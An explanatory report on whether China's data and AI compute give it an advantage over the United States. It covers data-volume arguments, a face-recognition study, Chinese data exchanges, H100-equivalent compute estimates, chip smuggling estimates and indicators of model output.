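The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee made the best-known case that a country with more data builds stronger models. In a line CSET quotes from his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he compared data to oil and called China "the new Saudi Arabia". Lee reasoned that the main discovery, deep learning, was already public, and that most of the remaining work was building products with it. He argued that ordinary engineers with a lot of data usually beat brilliant ones with little at this work. Since China had many competent engineers, he concluded that its data would be decisive.

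Population alone is a weak basis for this argument, since data from each extra user improves a model less than data from the one before. The argument is stronger when it includes how much Chinese companies could learn about each person. By 2019 more than 800 million people in China were online, and many paid for meals, bicycle hire and medical appointments by phone, which left records of daily life that American companies seldom had. Privacy rules were also weak when Lee wrote, and the police hired AI companies to analyse street camera footage, so private developers could learn from data the state had collected.

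### What 52 zettabytes contains

China's government publishes an annual estimate of how much data the country produces. The total for 2025 was 52.26 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), according to Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026). That was up from 41 zettabytes in 2024, according to Jin's *China to Generate 50 Zettabytes of Data This Year* (2025).

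The estimate comes from a survey. The National Data Resources Statistical Survey Working Group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* drew on 14,400 valid responses from every sector of the economy except international organisations. Chinese law requires respondents to answer truthfully and completely, but officials still have to extrapolate from them to the whole country, so the decimal places mean little.

Most of this data does not come from consumers' searches, messages and purchases, which add up to far less than the total of about 100 gigabytes per person per day. Xinhua attributes 26.92 zettabytes, just over half, to system software and AI, which in 2025 overtook connected devices such as household appliances, cars and drones for the first time.

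The AI part of that category cannot be mostly text. By March 2026 China was using 140 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). At about four bytes per token, a year at that rate would produce 0.0002 zettabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the category. The rest is presumably material such as system logs, copies, and generated images and video.

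Much of the data in the total also disappears soon after machines produce it. *全国数据资源调查报告出炉!我国年度数据生产总量高速增长*, a report by 刘 and 魏 (2026) for the state broadcaster CCTV, puts the 2025 total at nearly 30 times the storage capacity of all China's computing centres, so they could have kept only about 3% of it even if they had started the year empty. Phones and company machines hold some of the rest, but a security camera that records over its footage every week adds to the national total without leaving anything to train on.

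The same report gives China 27.44% of the world's data, compared with about 17% of its people. That share depends on an estimate of the data in all other countries, which did not take part in China's survey.

### Five ways to compare two countries' data

In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), Matt Sheehan proposed a better way to compare countries' data. He likened data to labour, because a country with many workers also needs them to be skilled and able to move to where they are useful. He split data into five dimensions and judged China and the United States on each. The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* lists his verdicts.

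| Dimension | Meaning | Ahead in 2019 | Sheehan's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | how many users and records | level | China has more users at home, American companies have more worldwide |
| Depth | how much of each person's behaviour the data covers | China | phones record trips, meals and appointments |
| Quality | how accurate and well organised the data is | United States | more reliable records, digitised earlier |
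| Diversity | how varied the people and situations are | United States | users in more countries and languages |
| Access | whether developers can get data from public spaces | China | street cameras and police contracts |

Sheehan illustrated data quantity by comparing WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, which had reached 1.1 billion users, with Facebook, which had 2.3 billion. A Chinese company could grow faster at home, but an American one could reach more users. He illustrated data quality with a model that predicts severe air pollution. If officials have misreported past pollution, the model learns false patterns however many years of records it has.

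Sheehan called his verdicts relatively subjective and invited readers to suggest ways of measuring each dimension. Some of the verdicts depend heavily on the product. The variety of Facebook's users in Brazil or Nigeria, for example, is of little use to a shopping app in China. Sheehan also thought China had an advantage in one kind of diversity, because its companies have detailed records of both rich city-dwellers and poor farmers, which could help them sell to other developing countries.

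CSET rejects national data totals altogether. It argues that a data advantage exists only for a particular application, and goes to the first country to have data for that application stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. On this view, a country with a million labelled scans is ahead of one with a billion unlabelled scans.

CSET considers China's commercial data unlikely to give its armed forces the edge that some Americans had feared. Military AI has to work in particular environments, with particular sensors and targets, and training a model on shopping records or selfies does little to prepare it for them. The argument is weaker for face recognition, because finding a shopper in a crowd is nearly the same task as finding a suspect.

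### Face recognition

Face recognition also provides the best evidence that more data leads to more products. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied Chinese companies that sold face recognition to the police in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022). A company with a police contract may get access to street video and labelled photographs that no private firm could collect. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

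But a police contract also brings money, prestige and political connections, which could help a company too. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared companies that had all won police contracts but had probably received different amounts of data. They matched 7,837 face-recognition companies to about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They called a company's first police contract "data-rich" if the local government area had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. The data-rich group had 387 companies and the data-scarce group had 532.

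They then counted the software that each company registered with the government before and after its contract, using a neural network to sort commercial products from those meant for government. The effect of the data is the difference between the two groups' gains:

effect of extra data = (gain after a data-rich contract) − (gain after a data-scarce contract)

After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had gained about 7.7 commercial products and the others about 5.8. The difference of 1.9 products (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9) is 20.2% of what the companies had made before their contracts. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products, a rise of 51.9%, so the companies did not make their commercial software at the expense of police work.

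The companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, which could explain the result. But the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. The effect remained when Beraja and colleagues controlled for companies' age, funding and earlier output, left out Beijing and Shanghai, or looked only at companies working outside their home province.

The evidence still has gaps. The number of cameras is only a proxy for how much data each company received, which nobody observed. In tests, the neural network assigned software to the right kind of customer only 72% of the time. A count of products also does not measure how well they work. Most of the gain came with any police contract, whether data-rich or not.

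Beraja and colleagues compare Chinese companies with one another, so their study cannot show that government data put China ahead of other countries. SCCEI's *Has Access to Government Data Given China's AI Firms an Innovation Edge?* still lists that claim among the study's insights. Beraja and colleagues write more cautiously in their introduction that the data "may have contributed" to the rise of Chinese firms.

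Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allow a comparison between countries. NIST runs companies' programs on photographs that it does not share with developers. In its verification test, a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Seven of the ten leading entries in August 2020 were Chinese, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*.

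In NIST's identification test, a program searches for one face among millions. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports results for a database of 12 million people. The programs were set so that only one in a thousand searches for someone not in the database gave a false match. At that setting, the two most accurate programs, from China's SenseTime and Japan's NEC, missed 3% to 5% of the people who were in the database. The other leading programs missed more than 8%.

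Sheehan had warned that a program trained on Chinese faces might struggle in Ethiopia or Norway, yet Chinese programs did very well on photographs from American police and immigration files. Either their developers had found other faces to train on, or the programs handled unfamiliar faces better than he expected.

Data volume is unusually valuable in face recognition. The task is narrow, so nearly every example is relevant, and the training footage looks much like the footage the finished product will handle. Each new person, camera angle and poor lighting condition adds something, and police can match names to faces, providing the labels developers need. The Chinese state also held data of this kind that private companies could not replace.

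Even in facial recognition, the advantage was temporary. SenseTime and CloudWalk, both Chinese, still led the identification ranking in spring 2022 (Biometric Update, *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*). By October 2024, a start-up from Kazakhstan, a country of about 20 million people, had the highest accuracy in four verification categories (Biometric Update, *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics image quality testing*). The leaders in early 2026 included Paravision from the United States, Innovatrics from Slovakia, CloudWalk and the Kazakh start-up (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company, announced top results in the identification test.

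Diminishing returns probably explain part of this. By 2021 the best face recognition programs ranked the right person first in about 99.9% of searches with good portraits, so more data could improve accuracy on such photographs only slightly. Companies also choose whether to enter, so a change in the rankings may partly reflect which companies have stopped submitting programs.

### Chinese text and language models

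Frontier language models learn mainly from text, much of it from web pages that developers in any country can copy. In Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use, about 5% of pages are in Chinese and more than 40% are in English. Chinese makes up an even smaller share of websites, around 1.5%. China has nearly a fifth of the world's internet users, so its people leave far less text on the open web than their numbers suggest.

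Some of the text that people in China write is held inside apps. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes WeChat as virtually ubiquitous in China. Its private messages are closed to outsiders, and other companies' crawlers cannot freely collect the articles people publish on it. These articles add to China's stock of data, but they can help only the developers who get access to them.

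A laboratory can reach the frontier without a large amount of user data. The three Chinese companies closest to the frontier on Epoch AI's scale in May 2026 were Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Tencent, which owns WeChat, was not among them. Alibaba has huge shopping platforms, but Moonshot and Z.ai have nothing comparable, and Moonshot built China's strongest model of late 2026. In the United States, Anthropic has never run a search engine or a social network, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on the same scale in November. Meta, with billions of users, has trailed Anthropic. User data may still help, since Google has both a great deal of it and strong models.

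Chinese developers often disclose how much text they train on. DeepSeek trained V3, released at the end of 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, almost the same amount as DeepSeek.

They disclose much less about where the text came from. In its paper, DeepSeek says it raised the share of mathematics and code and added languages beyond English and Chinese, but it does not give the share of each language. These choices suggest less reliance on national data, because mathematics and code are much the same everywhere. At four bytes per token, V3's training text comes to about 59 terabytes, roughly a billionth of the data that China produced in 2025.

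Chinese models have closed much of the gap with American ones since 2024, and this might seem to vindicate Lee. Many Chinese organisations now build large models. Jernite and colleagues count 15 that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four American ones. (The count leaves out American companies that keep their models closed.)

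The timing does not fit Lee's explanation, though. China already had its huge online population in 2018, and five years later its language models were well behind. The main changes after that were in the skill and methods of its laboratories. Lee expected China's largest lead to be in perception, meaning AI that interprets faces, voices and surroundings, and he was right about face recognition for several years. But the argument does not extend to models that learn from text anyone can download. India is also evidence against it, since India has more people than China but is not on Stanford HAI's list of model-building countries.

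Lee's critics did not foresee the rise either. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the South China Morning Post that computing power, talent, mathematics and the kind of data might matter as much as the quantity of data. Sheehan added that if systems could learn from data they generated themselves, as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero did, user data would become less valuable, and chips and researchers more so. This is close to what happened, since developers now train language models partly by having them attempt problems with checkable answers. But even if the critics are right that China has no great data advantage, its laboratories can catch up by other means.

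Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, may help explain the quality of Chinese models. American companies often say it does, but Jernite and colleagues are sceptical, because the companies' own records show that DeepSeek made very little use of their models. Jernite works at Hugging Face, which hosts these Chinese models and so has some interest in the question. If the American companies are right, some of China's most valuable training data came from American models, and no estimate of China's own data would include it.

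### Turning data into a market

China's government has treated data as a national resource. In April 2020 it named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In 2022 it set out rights to hold, process and sell data, without settling who owns it, and in 2023 it created the National Data Administration. The aim was to move data from the separate organisations that hold it to companies that could use it.

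*The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff report from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes exchanges that Chinese local governments have set up for organisations to list datasets for sale. The share of data transactions that took place on official exchanges, or that the parties registered with one, rose from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024.

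The 20% figure probably overstates how much trade the exchanges attract. The Commission puts the whole market at over 200 billion yuan a year (about $30 billion). The four exchanges with annual figures for 2023, in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing, together traded 10.1 billion yuan, about 5% of that. Registered private deals, smaller exchanges and growth in 2024 could account for the difference. The Commission also warns that the published volumes are patchy and sometimes contradictory. Most organisations still trade data directly with each other, and the large technology companies are reluctant to sell data they consider a competitive advantage.

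Since January 2024, Chinese companies have also been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of it. The rules initially value data at what it cost to produce, so a useless dataset that was expensive to make is recorded at a higher value than a useful one that was cheap. Some borrowers issued securities backed by data assets, until regulators stopped approving new ones in June 2026. Many of the issuers were local-government financing companies using the securities to get around debt limits.

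Counts of public datasets are also hard to compare between countries. Local and provincial governments in China had published 478,205 open datasets by 2025, while the US government's main site listed 363,521 in August 2026. The two totals cover different levels of government, and 85% of the data on China's open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023.

China has also begun to build datasets specifically for training AI. Officials reported more than 500 petabytes of "high-quality" datasets in September 2025 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Eleven months later the total was above 1,815 petabytes in 126,000 datasets (GDN Online, 2026). That is about 30,000 times the size of DeepSeek V3's training text, so most of it is probably images, video and sensor readings. The official standard tests whether a dataset measurably improves a model, which is a much better measure than size. But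 ministries and local governments that have to satisfy a national programme have a reason to label data generously, just as inventors have a reason to file patents when officials reward filing.

### Where specialised data could still matter

The Commission considers data a source of national power but agrees that the open web now gives developers little competitive advantage. It expects the advantage to come from data that nobody can scrape, such as factory records, private databases and machine readings. *数据要素发展报告（2025年）* (2025), from the Chinese government research institute CAICT, similarly describes an urgent need for specialised data in several formats as Chinese language models advance.

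Robotics is the most plausible case of a country building stronger models because it has more data. Developers of language models could start from decades of existing text, but there is no comparable archive of how a hand grips a cup or a machine part, so somebody has to record or simulate the movements. China has opened state-funded centres in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Hubei where people teach robots by demonstration, and the online retailer JD has launched an exchange for robotics data. CCTV reported that data from embodied AI, meaning AI that controls physical machines, grew 478% in 2025, though growth that fast usually starts from a small base.

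China's vast manufacturing industry and many installed robots could supply more data, which the Commission argues companies could package and sell to improve performance elsewhere. The objection CSET raised about military use applies here too, since a record of one factory's welding robots may be of little use in a factory with different machines and parts. The Commission's published examples are mostly of better logistics and public services, including drug deliveries in Wuhan, and they do not show that pooled industrial data has produced a stronger model.

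In medicine, the number of patients matters less than whether hospitals keep consistent digital records, because a model cannot learn from handwritten diagnoses until somebody digitises them. Sheehan judged in 2019 that American hospitals had an enormous head start in keeping such records, and China has since invested heavily in them. Beraja and colleagues note that governments hold much of the world's health data, and cite a contract that Britain's National Health Service signed with Amazon for AI medical services. A country with a single health system could therefore have more usable records than a larger country whose hospitals keep theirs separately.

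## How much AI compute does each country have?

Analysts can measure a country's AI chips more directly than its useful data, because a few companies design nearly all AI chips and report their sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which roughly 16 million were running. Estimating each country's share is harder. Epoch AI has published figures of about 5%, 10% and 15% for China's share, which differ mostly because it counted different things each time.

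### What an H100-equivalent measures

The H100 is a chip that Nvidia began to ship in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts every other chip into H100s by its rated speed, the number of 8-bit calculations it can do per second at its peak:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's rated speed ÷ H100's rated speed)

An H100 is rated at about 2 quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second. Google's seventh-generation TPU, a chip it designs for itself, is rated at 2.3 times that, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, its strongest chip of 2026, counts as about half an H100.

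Chips often run below their rated speed because they have to wait for data from their own memory. After American export rules capped the arithmetic speed of chips sold to China, Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with little arithmetic speed but very fast memory. Each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so the roughly 1.5 million that Chinese customers bought add only 224,000 H100 equivalents to China's total. However, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the H20 may still beat the H100 at inference (running a finished model for its users).

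Training speed also depends on how quickly chips can exchange results. For about a year Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, which counts as a full H100 because it matched the H100's arithmetic speed, even though its links to other chips were slower. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. One of its systems has 384 chips, while a comparable Nvidia rack has 72. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips deliver less in practice than their rating suggests because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

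The unit therefore probably understates what China can do with its H20s and overstates what it can do with its H800s and Ascends. Nobody has published a corrected national total. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an inference index that includes memory and links. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold.

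### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 15%

| Data | Period | United States | China | How Epoch AI assigns compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | by location of the clusters it could find |
| Ownership | end of 2025 | over 71%* | just over 5% | by the company that owns the chips |
| Customs and production | since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | by the country where the chips ended up |

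*The five largest American owners alone.

The ownership figure for Chinese companies, just over 5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, comes to a little more than a million. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies about 1.2 million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the ownership figure covers chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made, but excludes smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent.

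Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Including these chips raises China's stock to between 1.7 and 1.9 million, or about 9% of the world total. That total stays at 20 million because Nvidia had already recorded the chips as sales to buyers elsewhere.

That is close to the 10% from customs and production data. Customs records probably also capture some of the smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The remaining percentage point of difference could come from error or from the estimates covering different periods. Across the range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, China's share would be about 7% to 14%.

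The 15% from cluster data deserves the least weight. Epoch AI compiled it from public information about individual sites and found only a minority of the world's capacity, so the result depends on which sites it happened to find. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. This applies to China's total compute but not to its share, since many American sites are missing too. The figure is also older, and Epoch AI's ownership data show China's share falling over time.

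The American shares by location and by ownership differ less. Five American companies own 71% of the world's compute, and others such as SpaceX and CoreWeave own some of the rest, so Americans own more than the 72% located in the United States. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad.

A fourth way to divide compute is by who uses it. ChinaTalk estimated that China had 460,000 H100-equivalents of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of Chinese-made chips. These add up to 1.8 million, again about 9% of the world's stock. ChinaTalk's total rises to 2.8 million, or 14%, when it includes the roughly one million that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres.

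One of the largest foreign sites is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses with the American company Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips, the site is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

Rented compute is the least certain part of the total, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The time data takes to travel is not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies could use it for large training runs. The chips in a run exchange data mainly with one another, and a laboratory could keep the whole run in one foreign building. Rules on moving Chinese data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts the range from the two approaches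 at 2.5 to 2.8 million.

### How analysts estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reaches its figure of 660,000 by combining two estimates of the same flow. One starts from chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up by assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The resulting median is 530,000.

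The other estimate starts from the dealers who sell banned chips inside China, where selling them is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, using figures that journalists gathered, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gives 700,000. The combined 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, most of China's compute would be smuggled.

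The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which is based partly on how often the authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for about nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but they explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China in the indictment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The missing chips may be in China, but nobody has shown that publicly.

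ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is within Epoch AI's interval, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates build on a model for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public, so another large indictment could change it again.

Shipping records separately confirm that chips are smuggled into China, but they don't show the scale of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly half a percent of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme. C4ADS thinks its count almost certainly understates the trade.

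### China's official total

China's government publishes its own figure for what it calls intelligent computing, measured in exaflops (quintillions of calculations a second). CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) reports 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year.

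An exaflop figure is hard to interpret without knowing how precise the calculations are, because a chip can do more calculations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 does about 2 quadrillion a second with 8-bit numbers but only 1 quadrillion with 16-bit numbers. CAICT labels its figure for June 2025, 788 exaflops, as 16-bit, and the later totals appear to continue the same series. The right conversion is therefore

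1,590 × 10^18 ÷ 10^15 = 1.59 million H100-equivalents

This is a little below the 1.7 to 1.9 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the same date. An analyst who divided by the 8-bit speed instead would get about 800,000 and conclude that China had half as much compute. The agreement with Epoch AI is reassuring but may be partly luck, since officials could be missing smuggled chips while counting old or idle ones that Epoch AI leaves out.

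The same conversion gives a September 2026 total of about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. By official figures, China's compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold for the world, so China seems to have roughly held its share.

Older official figures do not fit this series. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports the industry ministry's figure of 90 exaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2024, and the Digital China Summit (2025) reports 748 exaflops from the same ministry for the first quarter of 2025. Intelligent computing's share of all Chinese computing power rose only from 32% to 35% over that period, so if both figures used the same unit, total computing power would also have grown more than sevenfold in three months. China could not have installed machines that fast, so the ministry almost certainly changed its unit, probably to a lower precision.

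A separate estimate by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur supports this. It put China's intelligent computing in 2024 at 725 exaflops, according to the reporter 谷. That is close to the ministry's new figure and eight times its old one. A chart that joined the ministry's two figures would wrongly show a boom.

Comparisons with supercomputer rankings have a similar problem. The South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) notes that China's totals are much higher than those in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, because China's totals count simpler calculations. At least part of any ratio between the two therefore comes from the difference in units.

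### The ranking that put the United Arab Emirates second

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by TRG Datacenters, puts the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million. It lists Saudi Arabia at 7.2 million, South Korea at 5.1 million and China, in seventh place, at 400,000. The figures for the ten listed countries add up to 79 million, about four times what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

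TRG took its figures from Epoch AI's cluster data, which include planned sites as well as existing ones. Nearly all of the Emirati total comes from two Abu Dhabi entries that Epoch AI marks as planned, one of 20 million H100-equivalents for 2030 and one of 2.5 million for 2029. Both belong to the same campus, so TRG may also have counted some capacity twice. TRG lists 6.4 gigawatts of power for the country, more than the five gigawatts planned for the whole campus.

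Epoch AI estimated both sizes from stated power capacity and expected completion date, and calls the estimates very rough. South Korea's 5.1 million comes from a single planned site.

Half of the American total is even less certain, because the largest American entry, also 20 million, is a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI marks as "Unlikely". The other large planned sites in the United States add up to only about 17 million, so TRG could hardly have reached 39.7 million without counting that campus.

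The error is apparent even without Epoch AI's data. TRG says the Emirates have about 188,000 AI chips. To supply 23.1 million H100-equivalents, each chip would have to be about 120 times as fast as an H100. Nvidia's B200, the leading chip of early 2025, is about 2.5 times as fast.

Including planned clusters also lowers China's rank, because outsiders know little about what China intends to build. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters for that reason. China ranks second in Epoch AI's data if only sites that existed in May 2025 are included.

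### How much of a country's compute one laboratory can use

Even an accurate national total is far more than any one laboratory has. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's stock and several times what all Chinese companies had bought legally.

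These companies use much of their compute for other things, such as choosing which advertisements and social media posts to show, or renting it to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Ownership data therefore show them with almost no compute.

Epoch AI's tentative estimates of what the leading American laboratories could use at the end of 2025 are much smaller than the national total:

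| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | its disclosed power capacity |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | a leaked comparison with OpenAI and known sites |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | its data centres in Memphis and elsewhere |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's | Google's split between cloud and internal use |
| Meta's AI laboratory | roughly half of Meta's | outside estimates |

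The five laboratories together probably had less than half of the world's running compute. Epoch AI cannot tell whether Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI, although Google owned far more than OpenAI rented. Each laboratory divides its compute among research, training and serving users, so a single training run gets only part of it.

OpenAI alone had about as much compute as all of China's data centres. This comparison is rough because it compares running chips with chips sold and leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI has not yet divided China's stock by company, so its data don't show how much compute Moonshot or DeepSeek can use, which matters more for their models than the national total.

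The concentration of compute among laboratories can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which shifted that compute to a rival laboratory without changing any country's share.

### Huawei's data centre and chip output

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is based on satellite images of the buildings and cooling equipment and on company statements. This is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would have about 3% of the largest site's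 capacity in early 2028.

Chinese officials count 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. The count is a poor measure of their size, because 10,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips provide only about 3,400 H100-equivalents of compute, or 0.3% of Colossus 2's total.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are on average almost seven times as fast, so the gap in compute is much wider, with Huawei's chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates.

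The main limit on Huawei's output is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese factories make little of it. Half of Huawei's chips for 2026 use slower memory, and more than a quarter depend on Korean memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

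Estimates of Huawei's output are uncertain too. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares figures for 2025 that range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). It favors the higher figure because SemiAnalysis explains its estimate in far more detail. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

The choice of estimate affects how far behind Huawei looks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Starting from the 530,000 H100-equivalents that You et al. estimate for 2025, this would require Nvidia's output to more than quadruple from 2026 to 2027. The Council probably started from a much lower figure. Both sources still agree that Huawei cannot catch up this decade.

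An official at a Chinese government research centre expects China's intelligent computing capacity to approach 10,000 exaflops by 2030. If that figure is for 16-bit precision, it equals about 10 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what Nvidia should ship in 2026 alone.

American export policy could change China's share of AI compute faster than Huawei's chip production can. The Council considers a case in which the United States lets China buy three million Nvidia H200 chips in one year. Each H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so those sales would add more compute than all of China's data centres had at the end of 2025.

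## Which indicator best predicts the models a country builds?

Of the common indicators, compute comes closest to predicting which country builds the strongest AI models. By Epoch AI's latest estimate, the United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, and the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. China leads in papers, total citations and patents. A compute lead as large as the American one should keep China more than a year behind, but most testers have found gaps of three to eight months.

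### The indicators beside the 2025 model count

The table sets each indicator beside the number of notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025.

| | United States | China | Europe | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 | none listed | 5 |
| AI papers, 2024 | 12% | 29% | 18% | 12% | 3%* |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 13% | 21% | 20% | no figure | no figure |
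| Papers in the top 100, 2024 | 46 | 41 | about 24* | 4 | below the top ten |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12% | 74% | 3% | 0.4% | about 6%* |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | no figure | 164,850* | 50,460 | 5,960 |
| AI compute, 2026 | 72% | about 10% | part of the other 18% | part of the other 18% | part of the other 18% |

*South Korea's paper share is Hung's figure for 2025, and its patent share is calculated from its patents per head. The European figures for top-100 papers and researchers are totals for only the countries that Stanford HAI charts. Paper shares exclude papers whose country is unknown.

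Publication counts are the worst predictor. Europe and India both published more papers than the United States, while South Korea, third in notable models, published only about 3% of the total. Citation counts also overrate Europe, placing it nearly level with China. Counting only the 100 most-cited papers ranks the top two countries correctly but puts Britain, Germany and Switzerland well ahead of South Korea. The researcher count leaves out China and gives ten European countries a combined three quarters of the American total.

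A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of places and d is the difference between a place's two ranks. The rank correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For the five places in the table, the correlation with the model count is −0.1 for papers, 0.7 for top-100 papers (if South Korea has fewer than India) and 0.9 for patents.

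Patents score highest because they put South Korea, Europe and India in the right order and swap only the top two. But most people want to know which of the top two leads, and patents get that wrong by six to one. A random ordering of five places would score 0.9 or better one time in 24, so an analyst who tries several indicators could easily find one that scores well by luck.

The same test doesn't work for compute, because the estimate gives separate shares only for the United States and China. Counting data centres is easier, but the count doesn't reflect their size. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and only 449 in China, although China probably has more AI compute than any country except the United States.

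### Weaknesses of the model count

American and Chinese organisations built at least 80% of the 95 notable models of 2025, so the rest of the ranking depends on a few models. LG's research arm built four of the five models that put South Korea third.

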